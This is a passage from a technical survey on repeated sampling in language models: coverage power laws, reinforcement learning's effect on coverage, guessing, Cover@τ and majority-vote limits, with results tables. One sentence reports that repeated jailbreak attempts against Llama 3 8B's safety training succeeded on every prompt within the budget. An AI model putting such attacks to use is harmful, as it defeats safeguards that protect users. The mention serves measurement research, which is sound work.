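| 4 | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 52.6% |
| 128 | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| 256 | 53.2% | 54.2% |

The mixed group did better at every budget, even though the other three models were less accurate than Llama on single answers. One of them, Qwen2 7B, scored 24.2%, compared with Llama's 41.6%. The unusually large gap at 32 candidates may be partly due to chance, but the other results suggest that adding a second or third model can provide useful variety when changing the temperature can't.

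## Adding candidates when correct answers can be checked

With a perfect checker, accuracy equals coverage, so adding candidates never lowers accuracy. Unit tests for programs and proof checkers for formal mathematics come close to perfect. But each doubling of the budget tends to raise accuracy less than the last, because the model almost never gets the remaining questions right.

### From one question to a whole benchmark

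If each candidate answer to a question has probability p of being correct, coverage with N candidates is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that all N are wrong. Doubling N squares that chance. With p = 10%, the chance that all are wrong is 43% for eight candidates, 19% for 16, 3% for 32 and 0.1% for 64.

A benchmark's miss rate, the share of questions with no correct candidate, is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over its questions. As N grows, the easy questions soon add almost nothing to this average, and the remaining misses come mostly from questions with a very small p. The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks with the same single-answer accuracy. In the first, every question has p = 23%. In the second, half the questions have p below 10%, a quarter below 1%, an eighth below 0.1%, and so on.

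| Budget | Coverage, equal difficulty | Coverage, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 56% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 78% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | 94% |

On the mixed benchmark, the miss rate falls as a power law in N. With N candidates, a model has probably solved the questions with p well above 1/N and missed those with p well below it, so the miss rate is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/N. If the share with p below any small value x is proportional to xᵃ, the miss rate is proportional to N^(−a). In the mixed benchmark, a = 0.3.

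The exact version replaces (1 − p)ᴺ with e^(−Np), which is nearly the same when p is small. If the density of questions near p = 0 is C × p^(a−1), the miss rate is

∫ C p^(a−1) e^(−Np) dp ≈ C Γ(a) N^(−a)

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove this result and, under mild conditions, its converse: a power law in the budget implies that the density of hard questions has this shape.

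The exponent a determines how much a larger budget helps. Doubling the budget removes a fraction 1 − 2^(−a) of the remaining misses. Halving the misses requires multiplying the budget by 2^(1/a), as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

| Exponent a | Misses removed by a doubling | Budget increase needed to halve the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times |
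| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |

Suppose a = 0.3 and a model has missed 20 of 100 questions after 100 candidates. It would still miss about 16 after 200 candidates and 10 after 1,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Pythia, a family of small open models, using 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average over all problems followed a power law. The power law doesn't always hold. In a separate test of attempts to get around models' safety training, at least one attempt succeeded against Llama 3 8B on every prompt within the budget. There was no tail of very hard prompts, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

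Some questions may have p = 0, in which case no budget is enough. Bay and Yearick show that coverage then levels off at one minus the share of such questions. But a finite sample can't distinguish these questions from very hard ones. On a question with p = 0.3%, a model would still fail 1,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Ten thousand candidates per question

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage over this whole range. They drew 10,000 candidates per question from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 70B Instruct, using 128 questions from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. Coverage eventually passed 95%.

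For the 8B model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.4% with 10,000. Majority vote, best-of-N and weighted best-of-N levelled off at around 100 candidates, and the largest gain from any of them from there to 10,000 was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't return a rare correct answer, and the reward model often failed to pick one out.

Those coverage figures imply an exponent of about 0.5, so each doubling of the number of candidates reduced the number of unsolved questions by roughly 30%. The estimate is imprecise because only two questions remained unsolved at the end. With four unsolved, the exponent would have been below 0.4. Brown and colleagues also found that some models and tasks, such as the 8B model on formal proofs, didn't follow their fitted curve closely.

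When a checker exists, repeated sampling can make a weak model competitive. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one candidate per issue and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With the same supporting software, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, and one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39.

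Unit tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could give different results for the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Tests that accept wrong programs are a greater concern with a large budget. If 1% of wrong candidates pass, a model that can't solve a problem has a 63% chance of producing at least one false pass in 100 attempts.

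### Coverage in newer reasoning models

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on open-weight reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. They released 1.4 million candidate answers to competition mathematics problems and to questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of graduate-level knowledge, with 80 per question. The first two rows below use 120 competition problems, and the third uses 3,600 SuperGPQA questions.

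| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Coverage with 80 candidates | All 80 candidates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 20 model configurations | 56.5% | 82.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.6% | 91.7% | 43.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort, on SuperGPQA | 45.0% | 81.9% | 9.5% |

In each row, doubling the number of candidates removed 13% to 16% of the remaining misses on average. Newer models therefore start from a much higher accuracy, but their returns still diminish steeply. Even the Qwen model, the most accurate of the 20 on single answers, was right every time on fewer than half the questions.

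Longer reasoning can also raise coverage. On 186 more recent competition problems, gpt-oss-20b reached 72.6% coverage with 80 candidates at low reasoning effort, 91.9% at medium and 93.5% at high. A high-effort candidate can take far more computation than a low-effort one, so these figures don't compare equal amounts of computation. About 16% of the high-effort replies reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while no low-effort reply did.

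### How reinforcement learning changes coverage

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This usually improves single-answer accuracy but can reduce coverage at large budgets.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics and measured coverage at T = 0.6. The results after training are averages over three runs.

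| Budget | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

As the number of candidates grows, the trained model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 3 and then disappears. At 256 candidates, all three runs score below the original model, but only by 0.2 to 1.5 points. These results are stronger evidence that training stops helping at large budgets than that it hurts.

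Zhou traces the losses to questions that the original model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Training sampled eight attempts per question at a time. For a question solved in 1% of attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time, so training rarely reinforces the correct approach, and updates from other questions can make that approach even less likely. The size of the loss is unclear because the paper lists 654 lost questions in this group but only 201 across all groups.

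Results from a modified training method support the explanation. The method kept the trained model close to the original on questions where the original had failed all eight trial attempts. Coverage with 256 candidates rose to 73.0%, and single-answer accuracy rose to 29.0%.

The length of training also matters. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-answer accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 candidates fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

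Their explanation starts from the coverage formula. When p = 1/8, the model has a negligible chance of failing a question 256 times in a row, so making the solution more likely can't improve coverage at that budget. But it can still concentrate the model on fewer approaches. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its coverage with 256 candidates rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

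*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured this narrowing directly by counting the distinct correct solutions among eight attempts. After training, the average number of such solutions beyond the first fell by 42% to 72% in the larger models and by about 98% in the smallest, even in cases where the chance of at least one correct attempt rose.

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its coverage falls. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that some problems with no correct answer in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of previously solvable ones became unsolvable. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always put a model behind at larger budgets. Wu and colleagues found that the trained model Polaris-4B-Preview stayed ahead of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, although its lead narrowed. They drew 128 candidates per question, which may be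 too few to show a reversal. In Zhou's data, the reversal appeared only between 64 and 256 candidates.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On mathematics benchmarks, a candidate usually counts as correct when its final answer matches the reference, even if its reasoning is wrong. A very large sample can therefore contain correct answers that the model reached by luck.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and judged more than 90% of them valid. For questions the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 solutions were valid, one was invalid, and three matched a wrong answer in the answer key. The larger Llama model never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so it got no credit for the question.

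This is good evidence for grade-school problems that a model solves fairly often, but the hardest group contained only five questions. It provides little evidence about questions that a model gets right once in thousands of attempts.

Wu and colleagues did reach such questions when they tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. After GPT-5 screened out lucky answers, 13,312 candidates solved no more questions than 1,024 did. If the misses had followed a power law with a = 0.3, the thirteenfold larger budget would have solved about half of the remaining questions.

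GPT-5 checked the reasoning on any question where at most 32 of 1,024 answers were correct. It received the problem, the candidate's working and several human-written solutions, and decided whether the argument was valid. The instructions asked for a logically complete argument, so GPT-5 may also have rejected some sound solutions that left out steps. Coverage plateaued when it depended on GPT-5 accepting the reasoning, but kept rising when it was based on final answers alone.

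AIME answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones, but random guessing can still succeed with budgets this large. Picking at random from the 1,000 possible answers would produce the correct one at least once on 64% of questions with 1,024 attempts, and on almost all questions with 13,312.

MATH may have a similar problem, since many of its answers are short numbers. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one candidate and 57% with 10,000. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 candidates. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia had seen too little code in training, but the difference would also arise if many of its MATH answers were lucky guesses, because a working program is much harder to produce by chance.

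### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

If a question has k options, N random guesses include the correct one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᴺ.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 8 guesses | 16 guesses | 64 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7% | 42% | 67% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

Real models, though, favor some options over others. SuperGPQA questions have up to ten options, so 80 random guesses per question would be expected to miss at most one of the 3,600 questions. gpt-oss-20b missed 650, even though its single-answer accuracy was more than four times that of random guessing. It presumably kept choosing the same few wrong options.

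One remedy, proposed in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), is to pool the options of several questions and ask the model to match each question with its answer. Pooling five four-option questions gives 20 options, which cuts the chance of guessing each answer correctly from 25% to 5%. With 16 independent random attempts, coverage of a question would then be 56% instead of 99%.

On Hi-ToM, guessing might explain part of the gain that Wu and colleagues reported from mixing temperatures. Their GPT-5 check covered only AIME. For Hi-ToM, however, they used a stricter test than matching the final answer, counting a candidate as correct only if it had every character's belief right at every step of the story.

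This rule makes it harder to succeed by guessing, but still possible. Suppose a question required three steps, each with 15 options and one correct choice. A blind guess would succeed once in 3,375 attempts on average. The 1,024 candidates at a single temperature would cover 26% of such questions, while the 12,289 candidates in the mixed-temperature pool would cover 97%. The actual number of steps varies, and a model that can rule out some options would do better than blind guessing.

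The paper's results suggest that luck played a part. With 1,024 candidates at T = 0.6, Qwen3-0.6B had 71.5% coverage on Hi-ToM, almost twice the 37.0% of the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models sometimes solve these questions for spurious reasons.

The other result comes from their early-stopping method, which stops sampling a question once the candidates at every temperature agree. The method lowered Qwen3-1.7B's coverage by 13 points on Hi-ToM but did not lower it on the other four benchmarks. On most of the lost questions, the candidates had probably agreed on a wrong answer before sampling could produce a rare correct one. Those rare correct answers could come from lucky guesses or sound reasoning, so guessing could account for part of the Hi-ToM gain. Finding out how much would require reading the reasoning.

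### Cover@τ: counting only reliable solutions

Coverage gives full credit for a question solved once in 10,000 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The threshold is 20% of attempts for Cover@0.2 and 80% for Cover@0.8.

Two models can both have 50% single-answer accuracy if one solves each question in half of its attempts and the other always solves the same half of the questions. The first model has a Cover@0.2 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of 0%, while the second has 50% on both.

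Ordinary coverage is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@N = ∫₀¹ N(1 − τ)ᴺ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

With one candidate, every threshold has equal weight, so the area under the Cover@τ curve equals single-answer accuracy. With 256 candidates, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. Coverage at a large budget therefore measures almost entirely whether a model ever succeeds.

Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a set of probability questions that has only 30 possible answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage with 8,192 candidates. On a harder version, its coverage at large budgets was higher than that of models trained from it by reinforcement learning, but its score dropped sharply when τ rose to just 0.025.

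The measure can also distinguish models with similar single-answer accuracy. The table shows averages over five mathematical tasks that differ from the training problems. GRPO, GSPO and KL-Cov are reinforcement learning methods.

| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
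| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

GRPO and GSPO are almost level on single answers. GRPO solves more questions at least occasionally, while GSPO solves more of them reliably.

Cover@τ reduces the effect of guessing only if τ is well above the chance rate. On four-option questions, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a guesser would score 100% on Cover@0.2 if p were known exactly. A model with a fixed habit, for example always choosing option B, could pass even a high threshold on questions where B is correct.

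Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues address that weakness in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) by changing the answer options between attempts. They reorder the options, remove some or add "none of the above", and give credit for a question only if the model answers a set share of the versions correctly. On a medical benchmark with 26 altered versions of each question, GPT-4o's score fell by at least ten points when it had to answer every version correctly.

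A high threshold isn't always appropriate. A programmer whose unit tests rarely accept a wrong program can rely on correct solutions that appear in only 1% of attempts, since 256 candidates have a 92% chance of including one. Cover@0.2 would count that problem as unsolved, so coverage at the planned budget is the better measure for this programmer.

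## Adding candidates under majority voting

When no reliable checker is available, majority vote is the simplest way to choose among candidates, but a larger budget doesn't always make it more accurate. As votes accumulate, the result settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. Adding candidates therefore raises accuracy on questions where the modal answer is right and lowers it on questions where the modal answer is wrong.

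### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

The argument takes four steps for a single question at a fixed temperature:

1. Each candidate gives answer a with some probability p(a), independently of the other candidates.
2. As the number of votes N grows, the share of votes for a approaches p(a). The typical error is √(p(a)(1 − p(a))/N), which is at most 5 percentage points with 100 votes and 0.5 points with 10,000.
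3. Suppose the modal answer is more probable than every other answer by at least Δ. If each share is less than Δ/2 away from its probability, the modal answer has the most votes.
4. The chance of this approaches 1 as N grows, so the vote almost always returns the modal answer.

Accuracy on the question therefore approaches 100% if the modal answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Across a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. This ceiling depends on the model, the questions, the prompt and the temperature, but not on the budget.

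Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* that extra votes never lower accuracy on a question where the model's most likely answer is right. They also show that accuracy approaches 50% as votes are added if the right answer is tied with one other answer as the most likely.

When the most likely answer is wrong, accuracy tends towards zero as votes are added, but it can rise first. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and two wrong answers have 45% and 15%. With ties broken at random, accuracy is 40.0% with one vote, 40.6% with three and 41.5% with five. Accuracy rises at first because the wrong votes are split between two answers, but with enough votes the 45% answer almost always wins.

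### How accuracy can rise and then fall

Voting helps on some questions in a benchmark and hurts on others. Suppose a model solves half the questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.4, and each question has only one wrong answer.

| Votes | Questions with p = 0.9 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
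| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 11 | >99.9% | 24.7% | 62.3% |
| 101 | >99.9% | 2.0% | 51.0% |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easier half and lowers it by 4.8 on the harder half. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easier half and lowers accuracy by another 3.5 on the harder half. After that, accuracy barely improves on the easier half and keeps falling on the harder half. With 101 votes, accuracy is 14 points lower than with a single candidate, although coverage is nearly 100%.

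The modal ceiling in this example is 50%, but accuracy is higher at every budget in the table. The ceiling is the value that accuracy approaches as the number of votes grows. Accuracy can be above it at small budgets because a vote over few candidates sometimes picks the correct answer to a question whose modal answer is wrong.

Accuracy can also fall before it rises. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.6 on the easier half of the questions and 0.1 on the harder half, overall accuracy is 35.0% with one vote, 33.8% with three, and 49.0% with 101. It dips at first because accuracy on the harder half falls quickly, while accuracy on the easier half rises slowly. A trial with three or five votes can therefore show a drop in accuracy even when a large budget would raise it.

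Lingjiao Chen and colleagues described this kind of reversal earlier, in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024). According to Bay and Yearick's summary, voting accuracy didn't move steadily in one direction as the number of calls grew, because the benchmarks mixed easy and hard questions.

### Where real votes level off

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting and coverage using candidates that other researchers had released. The MATH-500 candidates came from Llama 3.2 1B at T = 0.8. Brown and colleagues drew the GSM8K candidates for 128 questions.

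| Model and benchmark | Candidates per question | Single-answer accuracy | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy reached 45% by about 64 candidates and changed little after that. At 256 candidates, a correct answer was in the pool but lost the vote on about 43% of the questions (215 of 500). For the 8B model on GSM8K, this happened on about 13% of the questions (17 of 128).

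Voting still beat a single candidate in all three cases, by 4 to 18 points. The paper's title, *When More Sampling Hurts*, applies to individual questions whose most common answer is wrong. Average accuracy on these benchmarks levelled off, without the large fall seen in the made-up example.

### The effective number of answers

Two questions can each produce 20 different answers and still behave very differently under a vote. On one, nearly all the candidates might agree, with 19 answers appearing only once. On the other, the votes might be evenly spread. The effective number of answers captures this difference:

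1 / Σ p(a)²

The sum of the squared vote shares is the chance that two random candidates agree, and the effective number of answers is 1 divided by that sum. If one answer gets every vote, the effective number is 1, and if ten answers are equally common, it is 10. The eight made-up candidates for the bike-trip question gave four answers, with three, two, two and one votes. Their effective number is 64/(9 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about 3.6.

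For Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, the median was about 13, even with 256 candidates per question. Bay and Yearick suggest using this number to set the budget because they expect a vote to capture nearly all its gains within a small multiple of that number. The rule is a rough guide for a benchmark, but it can fail badly on a single question.

Consider a question on which the top answer has 70% of the probability and three others have 10% each. The effective number of answers is 1.9, and seven votes give the top answer a 96% chance of winning. On another question, two answers have 50% and 49%, and a third has 1%. The effective number is similar, at 2.0, but it takes about 27,000 votes to give the top answer a 95% chance of winning. The second question requires more votes because its top answer leads by only 1 percentage point, compared with 60 on the first.

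### How many votes a narrow lead needs

The top answer's expected lead in votes grows in proportion to N, while the random variation in that lead grows in proportion to √N. If the top answer's probability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, its expected lead is NΔ. For the vote to select it reliably, NΔ has to be several times larger than √N, which means that N has to be several times larger than 1/Δ².

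*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the model's most likely answer is correct, 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² votes are enough to keep the chance of a wrong result below δ. Here Δ is the gap in probability between the correct answer and the next most likely one. With 1/Δ² votes or fewer, the vote still fails on some questions with a probability that does not shrink as Δ does.

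The guarantee is conservative, requiring about 600 votes for a 10-point lead and a 5% chance of error. The table is instead based on a normal approximation and the assumption that all answers outside the top two are rare.

| Top answer | Second answer | Lead | Votes for a 95% chance that the top answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40 points | About 8 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 points | About 38 |
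| 35% | 25% | 10 points | About 160 |
| 32.5% | 27.5% | 5 points | About 650 |

Halving the top answer's lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed for it to win reliably. The same is true when the top answer is wrong, so accuracy on such a question can take hundreds of votes to fall to near zero. Average accuracy may plateau while results on close questions are still changing, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

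Liu and colleagues use a similar approximation to predict voting accuracy from a small sample. They estimate the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong answer on each question, calculate the chance that the right answer wins, and average over the benchmark. Using 40 candidates per GSM8K question from Llama 3 8B, they predicted accuracy to within one percentage point for budgets of ten or more.

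Their formula treats the two vote counts as independent, but each vote for one answer is a vote the other doesn't get. It therefore overestimates how quickly close contests settle. With only 40 candidates, it is also hard to tell which of two nearly equal answers is ahead. Neither problem matters much on a benchmark where most questions have a clear winner.

### Winning with less than half the votes

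Majority voting selects the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes, so a correct answer with 30% of the votes wins if each wrong answer has a smaller share.

In Bay and Yearick's analysis of MATH-500, the right answer was the most common answer on 45% of the questions, but it had more than half the votes on only 20%. More than half of the questions that voting got right were therefore ones that the model usually got wrong.

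The answer format affects how many wrong answers can split the vote. Suppose the right answer to an open-ended question has a probability of 30%, and the other 70% is spread over 35 wrong answers with 2% each. The right answer leads by 28 points. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same 70% is split among only three wrong answers, so at least one of them gets 23.3% or more. The right answer then leads by at most 6.7 points, and even with that lead, it takes more than 300 votes in total to give it a 95% chance of winning.

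Majority voting does worse when the wrong votes are split unevenly. If one wrong option attracts 35% of the votes, a right answer with a smaller share will eventually lose as more candidates are added. An answer with less than 25% of the votes can never be the most common on a four-option question, but it can be on an open-ended question, where votes can spread over more answers.

Models seem to favour particular wrong options, as gpt-oss-20b's repeated misses on SuperGPQA suggest. This could explain why voting helped less on GPQA than on GSM8K in Li, Feng and colleagues' experiment. But single-answer accuracy was also far lower on GPQA, so difficulty may explain the difference just as well as format does. When a model gets only about a third of the questions right, its most common answer is probably wrong on many of them. Voting lowers accuracy on those questions, which can cancel the gains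 on the rest.

### Numeric answers that don't scatter

Geometry problems are a useful test because they have numeric answers but can lead several candidates to make the same mistake, such as misreading a diagram. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving*, trained models that read a diagram and write a program or a Python script to calculate the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on three benchmarks: PGPS9K (1,000 test problems), Geometry3K (589) and GeoQA (754).

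| Votes | Qwen3-VL-8B, PGPS9K | Qwen3-VL-8B, Geometry3K | Qwen3-VL-8B, GeoQA | InternVL3.5-8B, PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 72.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 75.3 | 51.6 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 53.6 |
| 32 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 54.2 |
| 40 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 54.9 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, doubling the budget from 4 to 8 added about two points on each benchmark. Doubling it from 16 to 32 changed the number of correct answers by only one to three. The weaker InternVL model was still improving slowly at 40 votes.

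The Qwen candidates on PGPS9K came from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial solutions and extends them without random draws. The convergence argument assumes independent random candidates, so it doesn't strictly apply to these candidates. With random sampling at T = 0.9, accuracy on PGPS9K started lower and rose from 69.1% to 73.1% with 40 votes.

Kang and colleagues also checked how often wrong answers coincide. They had each model solve every PGPS9K problem in four formats, using either a symbolic program or a Python script, each with or without an explanation in words. When the 8B model got a problem wrong in two formats, it gave the same wrong number 39.8% of the time. Random picks from the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question would match 33% of the time.

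Errors can therefore scatter in a numeric format, but they don't always. In one of the paper's examples, a model misreads an angle of 101° as 104°, a mistake it can repeat in every format. On 8.7% of all problems, the model gave the same wrong answer in at least three of the four formats. The comparison with random picks is rough, though, because the researchers compared the model's top answer in each format, and top answers probably coincide more often than random samples.

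The benefit of extra votes depended heavily on the training data. When the researchers trained the models only on short symbolic programs, voting barely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the solutions. Adding Python scripts and explanations to the training data made larger budgets worthwhile.

### Prompts that win with one vote and lose with many

The best prompt for a single answer may not be the best for a vote. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one prompt leads a model to the right answer 40% of the time and to one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A second prompt leads to the right answer only 30% of the time, but to no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. The first prompt is better with one candidate, but with many votes its accuracy falls to zero and the second's rises to 100%.

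The ranking can also change when the right answer is modal under both prompts. The paper gives these probabilities for a GSM8K question:

| Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answers | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-back | 64% | 35% and 1% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| Step by step | 60% | 20% and 20% | 60.0% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

A step-back prompt asks the model to state the relevant principles before it solves the problem. It gives the right answer more often than the step-by-step prompt, but its errors are concentrated on one wrong answer. The right answer leads the most common wrong answer by 29 points with the step-back prompt and by 40 with the step-by-step prompt, which becomes the more accurate of the two at five votes.

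The researchers ran six models on six benchmarks: GSM8K, a version of GSM8K with harder numbers, MATH-500, and three high-school science subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They estimated the share of questions for which the most frequent answer is right and used it to calculate the accuracy each prompt would approach with unlimited votes. The table shows the averages for the four open models, in percent.

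| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | GLM-4 9B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| Step by step | 88.2 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| Break into sub-questions | 87.6 | 71.0 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| Step-back | 87.2 | 68.0 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Recall similar problems | 81.3 | 68.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The plain instruction to think step by step ranks first for every model, but it never leads the sub-question prompt by more than a point. It was also the best prompt at large budgets when the researchers compared prompts at equal cost. Errors were most evenly spread under this prompt for most models, and least evenly under the prompt to recall similar problems, which had the lowest limit for three of the four models in the table.

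About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed this pattern. In one exception, Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the best prompt was sub-questions with one vote, step-by-step with three to ten, and step-back with 20 to 1,000. A comparison of prompts is therefore reliable only if it is run near the budget the user plans to use.

In principle, choosing the prompt separately for each question would help far more. Llama 3 8B's accuracy with ten votes would rise from 86.0% to 97.4% on GSM8K and from 15.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500, but this would require an oracle that uses the correct answers to pick the best prompt for each question and to prevent voting where voting lowers accuracy.

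The models couldn't make these choices themselves. When Qwen2.5 7B picked a prompt for each GSM8K question, it chose the step-by-step prompt 99.7% of the time. When it judged whether a question was hard enough to answer only once, it tended to label questions easy, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary voting.

### Whether temperature can raise the ceiling

Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability at a single step, but it can change which final answer is most likely. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Suppose many moderately likely lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, and one very likely line leads to a wrong answer. The wrong answer can then be more likely at a low temperature and the right answer more likely at a higher one.

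Suppose the first token of a solution decides the answer. At T = 1, one token with a probability of 40% leads to a wrong answer, and six tokens with 10% each lead to the right one, which therefore has a total probability of 60%. At T = 0.5, the right answer has only 27% and the wrong one has 73%. The two are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.77. Adding candidates makes the majority vote more likely to be right above that temperature and less likely below it.

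If the six tokens all led to the same wrong answer and the single token led to the right one, raising the temperature would have the opposite effect. Whether a higher temperature raises the ceiling for a whole benchmark depends on which kind of question is more common, and only an experiment can determine that.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, added candidates at each temperature on GSM8K and MATH until voting accuracy stopped changing. As the temperature rose, single-answer accuracy tended to fall while the final voting accuracy tended to rise, often peaking near T = 1.0. The best temperature was lower for smaller budgets. Voting also took longer to settle at higher temperatures, which is expected if higher temperatures reduce the top answer's lead.

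This is direct evidence that temperature can raise the limit on voting accuracy, but the stopping rule was loose. A vote counted as settled once five more candidates changed accuracy by less than one question. Five more votes can't settle a question where one answer leads by 5 points, and gains and losses on different questions can cancel out. Some of the final accuracies may therefore differ from the true limits, especially at high temperatures.

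Du and colleagues found that the best temperatures for voting on MATH were mostly below 1.0. Both results could be right if Du and colleagues' 128 votes were too few to show the benefit of a higher temperature. The choice of models could also explain the difference.

Bay and Yearick propose a more decisive test, which they didn't run because it requires new sampling. It would use at least 200 problems and draw at least 256 candidates for each under several combinations of temperature, top-p and prompt variety. They predict that settings with a larger effective number of answers will have a higher voting plateau, and they say that a plateau of the same height across settings would count against them.

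Their prediction can't hold at every temperature. The effective number of answers should keep growing as a model's output turns into nonsense, but voting accuracy drops sharply at very high temperatures, as it did in Tang and colleagues' sweep. More variety can help only while it spreads votes among different wrong answers faster than it reduces votes for the right one.

Varying the prompt hasn't clearly raised the ceiling on majority voting either. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added different roles, instructions or solution ideas to the prompt. Solution ideas from four models raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MATH from 73% to 79% at 100 candidates, but varied prompts didn't consistently improve majority voting on MATH. A new prompt can raise coverage by producing a correct answer that was missing before, without making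 that answer the most common one.

Li and colleagues also tried adjusting the temperature as the votes come in. Their method draws five candidates and measures the gap between the two most common answers. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is small for the number of votes and raises it by 0.1 if the gap is large. It can adjust the temperature the same way again halfway through the budget.

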